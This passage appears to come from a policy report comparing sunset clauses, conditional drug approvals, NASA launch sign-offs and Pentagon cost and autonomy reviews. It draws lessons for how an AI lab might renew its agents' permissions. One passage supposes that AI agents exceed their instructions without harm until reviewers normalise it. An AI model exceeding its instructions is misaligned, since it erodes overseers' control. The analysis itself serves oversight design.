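Supporters now want to restore the power before a new Congress takes office in January. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, quotes Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing opponent of warrantless searches, as saying he had never felt so close to real reform. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) describes a letter in which 27 groups oppose attaching a renewal to the yearly defence bill. Their objection is reasonable whatever one thinks of Section 702, because few members will reject a whole defence budget over one surveillance clause. A lab could make the same mistake by renewing its agents' permissions as part of approving its annual research plan.

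### Renewals that became routine

As written, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 seems stricter than most sunset laws. A president who declares an emergency gains extra powers, but the emergency ends after a year unless the president gives notice that it will continue. Each chamber of Congress must also meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it.

In practice, presidents sign the notices and Congress has mostly not held the meetings. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has continued it. More than forty emergencies are in force. Neither chamber voted to end one until 2019, when both voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress failed to override the veto.

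Much of the difference from Section 702 comes from who has to agree to a renewal. The president can renew their own emergency powers with a short notice, without evidence or a vote. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that this kind of procedure was unconstitutional. Since 1985, Congress has had to end an emergency through a resolution that the president can veto, so in practice it usually needs two thirds of both chambers. The agents' 90-day permission at the invented lab would work the same way if the head of research could extend their budget by email and the head of safety could only object.

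Many of these emergencies support economic sanctions that Congress likes, so the renewals may also reflect agreement. It is hard to tell, since no one has to argue for any renewal.

The British Parliament debated its temporary terrorism law more but changed it almost as little. It passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Act let the police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. The powers were to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting them, later with a vote every year, until a permanent terrorism law replaced them in 2001.

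Members of Parliament could accept or reject each renewal order but couldn't amend it. A member who disliked one power therefore had to either keep it or vote down all the powers while bombings continued. The Labour opposition voted against renewal for much of the 1980s and early 1990s but lacked the votes to win. Larger changes came when ministers commissioned outside reviews and introduced new bills, which Parliament could amend. Finn examined expiry clauses in antiterrorism laws in *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010) and was likewise sceptical that an end date guarantees careful debate.

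An expiry date also does not guarantee that anyone learns from the law while it is in force. In a 2018 study of temporary laws in Israel, Bar-Siman-Tov found that lawmakers often fell short of the theory that treats such laws as experiments. An experiment needs someone to collect the results, and setting an expiry date does not assign anyone to do so.

### When laws really end

The clearest case of reflection is the American law on independent counsels, court-appointed prosecutors who investigated senior officials. Congress passed it in 1978, after Watergate, for five years at a time. The law lapsed in 1992, when many Republicans resented a long investigation of the Reagan administration, and Congress revived it in 1994. Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton then turned many Democrats against it too. By 1999 both parties had seen what an independent counsel with few limits on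 time or money could do to them. Starr and Attorney General Janet Reno, who had earlier supported the law, advised Congress not to renew it, and it expired that June.

Self-interest clearly played a part in this change of mind, but so did twenty years of experience. Investigations already under way could finish, and the one into former housing secretary Henry Cisneros continued until 2006.

The federal ban on assault weapons, by contrast, expired without a joint decision by the House and Senate. In 1994, Congress banned making or selling certain semi-automatic weapons and large magazines for ten years. An evaluation funded by the Justice Department found in 2004 that any effect on gun violence had probably been small, so legislators had evidence to use in reconsidering the ban. The Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension to another gun bill, but that bill failed, and House leaders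 did not hold a vote before the ban expired. If the ban had been permanent, its opponents would have needed to pass a repeal through a Senate where most members had just voted to keep it.

A temporary Israeli law lapsed for even less considered reasons. Since 2003 it had denied residency in Israel to most Palestinians from the occupied territories who married Israelis, and parliament had renewed it repeatedly. In July 2021 the vote to renew it tied, 59 to 59. The largest opposition party supported the restriction but voted against renewal to embarrass a new government. Parliament passed a similar law eight months later.

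The assault weapons ban and the Israeli law were both restrictions, so people had more freedom to act when they expired. Expiry favours whoever prefers the situation without the law, whether or not they are the more cautious side. Its effect on AI research therefore depends on what the end date applies to. If a lab's permission to run agents without approval lapses through deadlock, people go back to approving experiments, but if its rule requiring human approval lapses, the agents are free to continue. The Senate's AI testing bill puts its sunset clause on the testing programme, so if Congress can't agree in seven years' time, the programme will end, which is the less cautious outcome.

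### What went with genuine reconsideration

These cases are too few and too different to show how much any single condition contributes. Still, the reviews that led to changes had more than an expiry date to support them. Texas had permanent staff, which many of the states that dropped their reviews lacked. But staff alone would not have exposed the phone-records programme, because legislators first had to learn that it existed. A lab's reviewers would similarly need direct access to logs and incident reports, and the freedom to look for uses of a permission that nobody mentioned when applying for it.

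When legislators could amend a permission, they could refuse to renew it unchanged without ending it. Congress could add checks to FBI searches and keep Section 702, whereas members of the British Parliament could only accept or reject a whole package. Short extensions are less clearly useful. They can give people time to finish a real negotiation, but Congress used two in 2026 and still reached the third deadline without a deal. A lab could allow one short extension and require that the permission be narrowed if its approvers need another.

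Organised opposition may have mattered most. Privacy advocates in both parties have contested Section 702 for years, while hardly anyone contests the continuation of an old sanctions emergency. Opposition makes someone defend the renewal, although the assault weapons ban shows that it doesn't ensure a careful judgment. Opposition is also the hardest condition for an AI company to reproduce. The company can hire reviewers and keep better records, but few people inside it gain anything when an agent's permission lapses. It would have to give somebody the job of opposing renewals and enough independence to keep doing it after blocking a few.

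## The record of conditional and time-limited drug approvals

Drug regulators in the United States, the European Union and Japan sometimes let a company sell a promising product before anyone has shown that it works, on condition that the company finishes the proof while selling it. They differ in what happens if the proof is never completed, so their records allow a rough comparison between permissions that stand until someone withdraws them and permissions that end unless someone renews them.

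### Three procedures

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval in 1992, largely in response to AIDS. It allows the FDA to approve a drug that improves a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company must then run a confirmatory trial that tests for the benefit itself. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails or the company stalls, the FDA can ask the company to give up the approval, and must open formal proceedings if the company refuses. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* notes that drugs with accelerated approval formally count as fully approved from the start, even while the trial is pending.

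The EU has granted conditional marketing authorisations since 2006. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) checks that the benefits outweigh the risks on the data so far, that the company is likely to supply the missing data, that patients lack a good alternative, and that having the drug now is worth the remaining uncertainty. The European Commission then grants the authorisation for one year and sets obligations, usually clinical trials due by set dates. The company must apply for renewal and report its progress six months before each expiry. The committee then reassesses the drug, and the Commission decides whether to renew. Once the company has met its obligations, it can move to a standard authorisation.

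Japan's conditional and time-limited approval dates from 2014 and covers only regenerative products, such as transplanted cells and gene therapies. The company has to confirm that the product is safe, but the regulator only has to presume that it works. The approval lasts up to seven years, during which the company must follow every patient who receives the product. The approval lapses unless the company applies again before the term ends and shows that the product works.

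In Europe and Japan, an approval can remain valid past its end date if the company files its application in time, because the approval then continues until the authorities rule on the application.

| | Length of permission | If the company does nothing | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No end date | The drug stays on sale | The drug stays on sale |
| European Union | One year, renewable | The permission lapses | The drug stays on sale while the renewal is pending |
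| Japan | Up to seven years, sometimes extended | The permission lapses | The product stays on sale while the new application is pending |

So in all three systems, the product stays on the market while the regulator is undecided. In Europe and Japan, the expiry date adds a deadline for the company to submit evidence.

### How many permissions ended

The inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to the end of 2021. Companies had not completed the confirmatory trials for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its planned completion date. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* reports a higher share with incomplete confirmatory trials, nearly half of the uses that the FDA approved this way between 1992 and 2020.

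Cancer drugs are the largest group. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) identified 46 approved uses that were at least five years old. The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, ten (22%) had left the market, and seven (15%) still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports their finding that the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years across approvals from 2013 to 2017.

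Some of that fall is probably an artefact, because the researchers stopped counting in 2023. They could record a wait of up to ten years before withdrawal for a drug from 2013, but only about six for a drug from 2017. There were also only ten withdrawals.

The European Medicines Agency's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a report on the scheme's first ten years, lists 30 authorisations granted up to June 2016. By then, 11 had become standard authorisations, and companies had withdrawn two pandemic flu vaccines for commercial reasons. The other 17 were still conditional, and none had been conditional for more than five years. The EU had revoked or suspended none of the 30. It has since ended at least five: Lartruvo in 2019, Adakveo in 2023, Blenrep and Ocaliva in 2024, and Translarna in 2025.

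Japan had granted only eight of these approvals by March 2026. Two have ended without full approval, and five companies are still collecting data, with deadlines between 2028 and 2032. In October 2026 an advisory panel backed full approval for the remaining product, a spinal injury treatment called Stemirac, which would be the first of the eight to receive it.

### Avastin and Makena

The FDA gave accelerated approval to Avastin, a cancer drug made by Genentech, for advanced breast cancer in February 2008. The agency's advisers had voted 5 to 4 against approval. In the original trial, the drug delayed the cancer's progression by about five and a half months. In two later trials the delay was roughly one to three months, and no trial showed that patients lived longer. In July 2010 the advisers voted 12 to 1 in favor of withdrawing the breast cancer approval, and the FDA began that process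 in December.

Genentech demanded a hearing, the FDA's first on an accelerated approval, and asked to keep the approval while it ran another trial. Patients who believed that Avastin was keeping them alive testified for it. All six members of the panel sided with the FDA, and the commissioner ended the approval in November 2011. European regulators looked at the same trials and kept Avastin approved for breast cancer in combination with one chemotherapy drug, so the evidence was less one-sided than the panel's vote. Avastin stayed on the American market for other cancers, and doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer.

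The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 to prevent premature birth, based on one trial that measured how many women gave birth early. The confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, was meant to test whether the babies were healthier. It had started before the approval but became hard to run in the United States afterwards, because doctors who could prescribe the drug saw little reason to risk giving a patient a placebo. Most participants came from Russia and Ukraine. In March 2019 the company reported no benefit, either in early births or in the babies' health.

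The FDA's advisers then split 9 to 7 for withdrawal, and the agency did not propose it until October 2020. At the hearing two years later, Covis, which by then owned the drug, argued that the women in the trial were at lower risk than many American patients, and offered to narrow the drug's use and study it further. The panel voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market. Covis offered to withdraw it gradually, but the FDA ended the approval at once in April 2023, four years after the failed trial.

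In both disputes, the company was responsible for confirming the drug's benefit, but the FDA had to bring and win a case to withdraw approval. Makena's trial also shows that granting permission can make it harder to test whether the permission was justified. Similarly, a lab that gave AI agents to every team at once would have no team without them for comparison.

### Translarna

PTC Therapeutics makes Translarna for a genetic form of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. The EMA's committee rejected the drug in January 2014 but reversed its decision in May, and the European Commission authorised it in July. In 2015 a confirmatory trial missed its main target.

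An annual renewal ought to make it easy to stop at such a point, but the committee kept renewing the approval on condition that PTC run another, longer trial. Genentech and Covis both failed to get much the same arrangement from the FDA. The new trial missed its target too, in the patient group PTC had planned to use for the main analysis, although the results for all participants together looked better.

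In September 2023 the committee recommended against renewal. PTC appealed, and the committee confirmed its view in January 2024. The Commission, which normally follows such advice, sent the matter back to the committee that May. According to EMA (2024), the Commission wanted the committee to consider additional data from patients in ordinary treatment, and the agency also had to take account of a new court judgment on conflicts of interest among its outside experts. Muscular Dystrophy UK records further negative recommendations in June and October. The Commission declined to renew the authorisation on 28 March 2025 because, according to EMA's *Translarna*, "the effectiveness of the medicine has not been confirmed".

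PTC bore the burden of proof throughout and never met it, yet Translarna was on the European market for almost eleven years. Families had no comparable treatment, and many campaigned to keep the drug. PTC Therapeutics (2025) announced that, according to the Commission, individual countries could still use exceptions in EU law to supply it even after the non-renewal. French ministers ended public reimbursement in June 2025, as Institut de Myologie's *DMD* (2025) reports.

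### HeartSheet and Collategene

HeartSheet, made by Terumo, consists of thin sheets grown from a patient's own muscle cells, which surgeons lay on a failing heart. Japan approved it for five years in September 2015, after a trial with seven patients. Hospitals were slow to sign contracts and patients were scarce, so in January 2019 the health ministry extended the term to eight years. Terumo applied for full approval in September 2023, the last month of the extended term.

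The *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024) from PMDA, Japan's drug and device regulator, compares 49 patients who received HeartSheet with 102 who did not. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the HeartSheet patients died of heart disease at an estimated 1.9 times the rate of the others. The 95% interval ran from 0.8 to 4.4, so the data were compatible with either a modest benefit or serious harm. The regulator concluded that Terumo had not demonstrated efficacy, and a government council refused approval in July 2024.

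HeartSheet would probably have stayed on sale if the regulator had needed to prove from the same figures that it was useless or dangerous. This is the clearest case in the three systems where the burden of proof decided the outcome.

HeartSheet also looked much better on a standard scale of heart failure symptoms. After a year, 18% of its patients were in the two worst classes, against 61% of the comparison group. But the patients and doctors knew who had had the operation, which can bias reports of symptoms. An independent laboratory measured how well patients' hearts pumped. After six months, 7.9% of HeartSheet patients had clearly improved on this measure, against 16.5% of the comparison group. In 2015 the regulator had accepted deaths from heart disease as the main measure, which made it hard for anyone to choose the more favourable symptom scale later.

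Collategene, a gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by blocked arteries, is the closest example of an approval that simply lapsed. Its maker, AnGes, received a five-year approval in March 2019 and applied for full approval before the five years ended. Data from patients treated after the 2019 approval did not reproduce the earlier trial results. AnGes withdrew its application, and the time-limited approval ended in June 2024 without any official having to rule against the product. According to Pharma Japan, AnGes stopped selling it to prepare a new submission.

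Stemirac, a treatment for spinal cord injury, may be a case in which time-limited approval worked. Japan gave it a conditional seven-year approval in 2018, after an uncontrolled trial at one hospital in which 12 of 13 patients improved by at least one grade on a scale of spinal injury. Some recovery happens without treatment, so a comparison group was badly needed. The maker, Nipro, compared patients treated after the approval with untreated ones, and applied for full approval six weeks before the deadline. The Japanese news report *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初* (春夏冬, 2026) states that a panel endorsed full approval in a closed meeting and that the results of the comparison were still unpublished three days later. It is too early to tell whether the deadline produced good evidence or the panel was lenient.

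The contested cases took the following times to finish:

| Product | What started the clock | What stopped it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin (breast cancer), US | FDA moves to withdraw, December 2010 | Commissioner's decision, November 2011 | 11 |
| Makena, US | FDA proposes withdrawal, October 2020 | FDA decision, April 2023 | 30 |
| Translarna, EU | First advice against renewal, September 2023 | Commission decision, March 2025 | 18 |
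| HeartSheet, Japan | Extended term runs out, September 2023 | Refusal of full approval, July 2024 | 10 |
| Collategene, Japan | Term runs out, March 2024 | AnGes withdraws its application, June 2024 | 3 |

The American figures make the FDA look faster than it was, because the agency chooses when the measured period begins. For Makena, it waited 19 months after the trial results. The table also omits the delay in Europe, where regulators could have refused Translarna at any of several earlier renewals.

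### What the 2022 American law changed

Congress rewrote the rules for accelerated approval and withdrawal in December 2022, during the Makena dispute. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It must set the trial's conditions, such as enrolment targets and a completion date, by the day of approval. Companies report progress every six months instead of every year, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is now an offence. The FDA no longer has to hold a formal hearing, like those for Avastin and Makena, to withdraw an approval. The company gets a written explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a chance to appeal in writing, and the public can comment.

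The approval still has no end date. Congress made withdrawal easier but left it to the FDA to start.

An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the changes let the agency withdraw approvals "more quickly" (Medical Xpress, 2024). The first test supports this. The FDA proposed withdrawing Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, in July 2023 and finished in February 2024, after about seven months compared with 30 for Makena. However, the agency had warned in July 2021, 31 months before the withdrawal was complete, that patients in the confirmatory trial seemed to be dying sooner on the drug. The company stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States within a few months of that warning.

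One case is weak evidence, and withdrawals were already speeding up before the law passed. In 2021 the FDA reviewed ten cancer immunotherapy approvals whose confirmatory trials had failed. Companies withdrew four before a public meeting that April and several more over the next two years. The agency did this without new powers, by listing the failed cases together and asking the companies to defend them in public. A lab could do the same with its oldest permissions.

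The rule about starting trials early may matter more in the long run. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a 2025 analysis, found that companies finished confirmatory trials sooner when they had begun them before the approval. Companies with better drugs may also be more willing to start early, so timing may not explain all of the difference. Still, the rule is easy to copy. The hypothetical lab could refuse to sign its 90-day compute budget until someone had begun collecting the records needed for renewal.

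### Good selection or weak enforcement

Regulators can take a low number of withdrawals as a sign that they screen drugs well, since a regulator that approves only good drugs will seldom have to withdraw one. The EMA's first decade of conditional authorisations gives this some support. Its committee turned down 22 products, always because the risks seemed to outweigh the benefits, so approval was far from automatic. The report estimates that the 30 successful products reached patients about four years earlier than they would have with complete data. If most of those drugs work, the earlier access was a large benefit, and a stricter rule would have delayed it.

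But none of the 17 products still conditional in 2016 had held that status for more than five years. Translarna was among them, and its first confirmatory trial had already missed its target. The clean record is therefore weak evidence of how many of the products worked.

The American data allow a better test, because well-chosen drugs should show a benefit in their confirmatory trials. Liu and colleagues found that only 20 of their 46 cancer uses (43%) had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life. The FDA converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine were converted without such evidence. The agency often accepts a delay in the cancer's growth instead, which may be reasonable for some cancers. *Factors in Time to Full Approval* found that a quarter of the drugs it studied had low clinical benefit on a standard European scale when they were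 converted.

In the United States, weak enforcement therefore explains more of the record than good selection does. *National Comprehensive Cancer Network Guideline Recommendations of Cancer Drugs With Accelerated Approval* describes the same pattern of late trials and slow withdrawals after failed trials. The conversions to regular approval also suggest that a regulator reluctant to withdraw drugs can improve its statistics by lowering the standard for confirming them. A lab that reported how many of its agents' permissions had passed review would therefore need to report the standard used in the review as well.

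### Whether the default made a difference

Comparing the rates at which permissions ended can't show whether lapse by default drove the results. If it did, Europe should have ended more permissions than the United States. But Europe revoked none of 30 in its scheme's first decade, while ten of the 46 American permissions for cancer uses ended. However, all the American permissions had been followed for at least five years, and not all the European ones had. In Japan, two of the three products that came due lost their permission, but Japan admits such products on very little evidence.

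Drugs that were sold under both systems make a fairer comparison, because the product and the failed trial are the same:

- Blenrep, a blood cancer drug, failed its confirmatory trial in November 2022. Its maker, GSK, agreed that month to withdraw it in the United States. In Europe the EMA's committee advised against renewal the following September, GSK asked it to think again, and the authorisation ended only in early 2024.
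- Lartruvo, for a rare cancer, failed in January 2019. Eli Lilly said in April that it would withdraw the drug everywhere, and the EU revoked the authorisation in July.
- Ocaliva, a liver drug, lost its European authorisation in 2024 after a failed trial and a court fight. It stayed on the American market until September 2025, when its maker withdrew it at the FDA's request.

The US system, which sets no end date, was faster than the EU's at ending approval of Blenrep, slower for Ocaliva and about the same for Lartruvo. Three drugs are too few to measure the difference reliably, but the result fits the other cases, in which the company's willingness to fight withdrawal mattered more than whether approval expired by default. The EU also revoked the approvals of Lartruvo and Ocaliva rather than waiting for them to expire at the end of the year.

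The evidence that end dates bring in information is better, though still indirect. HeartSheet, Collategene and Stemirac all needed a new application, and two of the three companies filed in the last weeks of their terms. By the EMA's count, companies generally met their due dates, and only 11 of 87 obligations had their deadlines moved by more than a year. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (2019) reports a higher rate, with changes to 27 of 69 obligations, but it includes smaller changes. In the United States, by contrast, a trial could be years late without threatening the approval. The end date doesn't fully explain the European record, because most of the trials were already running when the EMA made them compulsory.

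Expiry dates may also make regulators more willing to approve. Companies asked for conditional authorisation at the outset in only 14 of the EMA's 30 cases. In the rest, it was first raised during the assessment, often presumably as an alternative to refusal. Japan would probably not have given permanent approval to HeartSheet, a heart treatment tested on seven people. *Japan's Conditional/Time-Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (2025) warns that the scheme risks endorsing costly treatments of unclear value at public expense. The heads of the invented lab might similarly approve something for 90 days that they would never approve permanently, but temporary approvals can last well beyond their original terms. HeartSheet's was extended from five years to eight, and Translarna's one-year approval lasted almost eleven.

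The EU is dropping renewals that it considers unnecessary. Under its new pharmaceutical law, ordinary authorisations will be unlimited by default, which the EMA expects to free staff for other work, according to Labmate Online's *EMA welcomes agreement to revise pharmaceutical law in European Union*. The law was published on 3 December 2026 and will mostly apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). Reserving reviews for unproven products makes sense for drugs because a tablet that passed a good trial will be the same ten years later, whereas a lab's AI agents change over time.

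## The record of sign-off in spaceflight, weapons programmes and pathogen research

At NASA and the Pentagon, the officials who sign off on a launch or a weapon work for the organisation that wants it, much as the two heads of the invented lab do, and delay loses that organisation money and damages its reputation. Their record is a closer guide to how an AI company's checkpoints might work under pressure than that of drug regulators, who do not sell the products they approve. The reviewers of dangerous pathogen research are further removed from the work, but they depend on researchers and funding agencies to tell them which experiments need a review.

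### The Challenger launch

By 1986 NASA had an elaborate procedure for deciding whether a space shuttle was ready to fly, and at every stage the people who wanted to fly had to show that they were ready. Contractors certified their parts in writing, project managers at NASA's centres reviewed those certificates, and the shuttle programme manager in Houston reviewed the result. About two weeks before launch, the head of spaceflight chaired a final review, and the mission's managers met again the day before launch.

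NASA was also trying to reach 24 flights a year. On 27 January managers postponed Challenger's launch because of high crosswinds and aimed for the next morning, when temperatures were forecast to be well below freezing.

That evening, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by telephone not to launch. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters, and cold rubber is slower to close a gap. The engineers wanted the rings to be at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, disputed their reasoning. One of them said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it.

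Thiokol's staff planned to leave the call for five minutes but stayed off for about thirty. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch. A senior executive, Jerry Mason, then asked the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

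Lund told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, that he had changed his mind because "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers couldn't prove it. Someone on the call asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who had kept arguing, to quantify his concern, but he had only the few flights already on the charts. Much more soot had got past a seal on the coldest of these flights, but some had also got past on a launch at 75°F. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though neither used a real joint. Because the evidence was inconclusive, the decision depended on which side had the burden of proof. Under NASA's usual rule, the launch would have waited because nobody could show that the joint was safe in the cold.

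The day before, managers had called off the launch for crosswinds without any such argument. NASA had limits for wind but none for O-ring temperature. The launch director told the commission that he would have expected the written launch criteria to include a 53°F limit, and that he would not have launched below it. This fits the experiments on failing projects, where a stopping rule that someone else had set in advance was among the most effective remedies.

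The most senior reviewers also did not know the extent of the seal problems. After seal damage on a flight in 1985, the booster project imposed a launch constraint, which bars further flights until someone resolves the problem or waives the constraint. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. One person could both set and lift this checkpoint, and neither the programme manager nor the head of spaceflight knew about it. Marshall also did not classify seal erosion as an anomaly, so it was not entered in the system that tracked faults from one flight to the next. The readiness paperwork for Challenger was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problems, and Marshall's managers did not report the argument with Thiokol to the officials who made the final decision.

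The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. But two of those managers, Lund and Mason, recalled a calm discussion of the engineering, and Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. They may have been sincere, since people under pressure do not always notice how it affects their judgment.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken the rules, but she concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that they had mostly followed them. The design allowed no damage to the O-rings. When a shuttle came back with O-ring damage in 1981, engineers studied it, concluded that there was a safety margin and approved more flights. Tests gave some support for that margin, since a seal held even with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. Each safe return made the damage look more normal,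 so slightly worse damage later seemed close to what they had already accepted, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance.

The commission puts more blame on managers who played down the problem in briefings and reports. Vaughan's account is more worrying for a lab, because honest approvers who follow every rule could drift in the same way. If agents exceed their instructions a few times without causing harm, the next reviewers may treat this as ordinary behaviour. Reviewers would notice the drift more easily if they compared each renewal with the original conditions instead of with the previous term.

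### What had changed by the time of Columbia

NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years after Challenger. It redesigned the booster joints, brought astronauts into management and set up a safety office at headquarters. The new joints caused no accident in the remaining 110 flights, but the organisational changes did not last as well.

In February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of foam from its fuel tank had hit the left wing during launch. The shuttle's original requirements did not allow debris to hit the orbiter, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report of that August. Foam had hit it anyway on many flights, and managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece had come off the same part of the tank and hit a booster. The next readiness review accepted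 that the shuttle was safe to fly before engineers had finished explaining what happened.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing to check for damage. Managers did not obtain them, partly because nobody could show that the pictures were essential. The board observed that engineers had again had to prove the situation was unsafe. This time much of the pressure came from the International Space Station's construction schedule, which had a target date in February 2004.

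The board also found that NASA's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for funding. It recommended an independent engineering authority to control all waivers of technical requirements. Such an authority would have prevented Mulloy from waiving his own launch constraint, but NASA still didn't have one 17 years after Challenger.

Accidents are a biased sample of NASA's decisions. The agency also postponed many launches, and nobody knows how many of those delays prevented a disaster. The two accidents suggest that managers found it easier to refuse a launch when a written limit required them to than when an engineer had to persuade them.

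### Weapons that end unless someone certifies them

The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 is closer to a default-off rule. It compares the unit costs of the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programmes with a baseline. An overrun of 15% is a "significant" breach, which the Pentagon has to report to Congress. A "critical" breach is an overrun of 25% against the current baseline or 50% against the original one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*.

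Since a 2009 reform, the law has required the secretary of defense to end a programme with a critical breach unless the secretary certifies that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would provide an acceptable capability, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that management can control costs, and that the programme is a higher priority than those that will lose funding to pay for it.

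Congress added the comparison with the original baseline in the 2006 defence bill, because the Pentagon could otherwise avoid a breach by updating the baseline. Four rises of 20%, each followed by a new baseline, would more than double a programme's cost without any single rise reaching 25%. The third rise would take the overrun past 50% of the original baseline. The invented lab would need the same protection if its checkpoint applied only to large increases in the agents' compute budget.

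Breaches are common. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 74 of them in 47 programmes between 1997 and early 2011 in *DOD Cost Overruns* (2011). The Congressional Research Service's count for 2007 to 2015 separates the two kinds:

| Year | Critical breaches | Significant breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1 | 4 |
| 2008 | 3 | 1 |
| 2009 | 7 | 1 |
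| 2010 | 4 | 4 |
| 2011 | 4 | 0 |
| 2012 | 1 | 0 |
| 2013 | 2 | 2 |
| 2014 | 1 | 1 |
| 2015 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 13 |

GAO noticed that breaches were more frequent in years with new reporting rules or a new president. New rules can produce breaches by themselves, but newly appointed officials may also have less reason to defend their predecessors' estimates. That explanation would be consistent with the experiments in which a new decision-maker was more willing to stop a failing project.

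Few of these programmes ended. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that wants a stricter law, has published two figures. Its *How Congress Can Improve Oversight of Weapons Programs Acquisition* attributes one cancellation to the 24 critical breaches, while its *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* counts four terminations among all 37 breaches. The difference may come from programmes that the Pentagon cut in its budget during a review. Even if there were four terminations, the programme continued after at least 20 of the 24 critical breaches (83%).

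The largest recent case is the Sentinel missile, the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile that dates from the 1970s. In January 2024 the Air Force reported a critical breach, with unit costs up by at least 37%. By July the estimated cost of the whole programme had reached about $141 billion, 81% above the 2020 estimate. The Pentagon still certified the programme because it concluded that no cheaper option would meet its requirements. It also withdrew the programme's approval for the engineering stage and ordered a restructuring, which meant a delay of several years.

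Even so, the certification may have been a genuine review. The law rightly requires the Pentagon to consider what continuing would cost and what the alternatives are, and past overspending doesn't answer either question. If the United States needs land-based nuclear missiles and can't keep the old ones going, an expensive Sentinel may still be the best choice. But the Pentagon wrote the requirements that ruled out the alternatives, produced the new estimate and signed the certificate, and nobody outside the department had to agree.

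The timing also makes termination hard. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* finds that more than half of the breaches between 2012 and 2021 came when a weapon was already in production. By then the factories are running and the armed forces have planned around the weapon. Some of the breaches were less alarming because they came from buying fewer units, which raises the cost of each.

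The Pentagon has refused to certify programmes when it had another way to meet the need. In 2008 it cancelled an Army reconnaissance helicopter programme, and the Army kept flying its older helicopters. In 2011 it cancelled a programme to develop a radio for military vehicles when cheaper models were becoming available. A lab that wants to be able to refuse the first renewal of an AI authorization should keep its manual procedures working until then.

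### The review of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which updates a 2012 policy, governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve these weapons before formal development and again before the military can use them, though some are exempt, such as certain defensive systems with a human supervisor. The main pressure against delay is fear that an enemy will get such weapons first. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review for urgent military need.

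The directive requires a weapon to go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning (Congressional Research Service, 2026). This requirement would suit AI research, where a new model can be used under a permission granted for an earlier one.

The public knows very little about how the senior review works in practice. In 2019, seven years after the directive's first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense (2023) infers that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. Developers may also have designed their weapons to stay outside the criteria by leaving the choice of targets to an operator. In that case, the policy would have worked without any reviews, provided that operators really chose the targets. DefenseScoop's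 *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say whether they had approved any weapon under the updated directive.

Congress has since required the Pentagon to report waivers. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver and give its reasons and expected duration. This makes it harder to use waivers quietly, but the stated duration is only an estimate, and a waiver can continue beyond it.

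On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The 2023 directive stays in force until another replaces it, so missing the deadline had no automatic effect.

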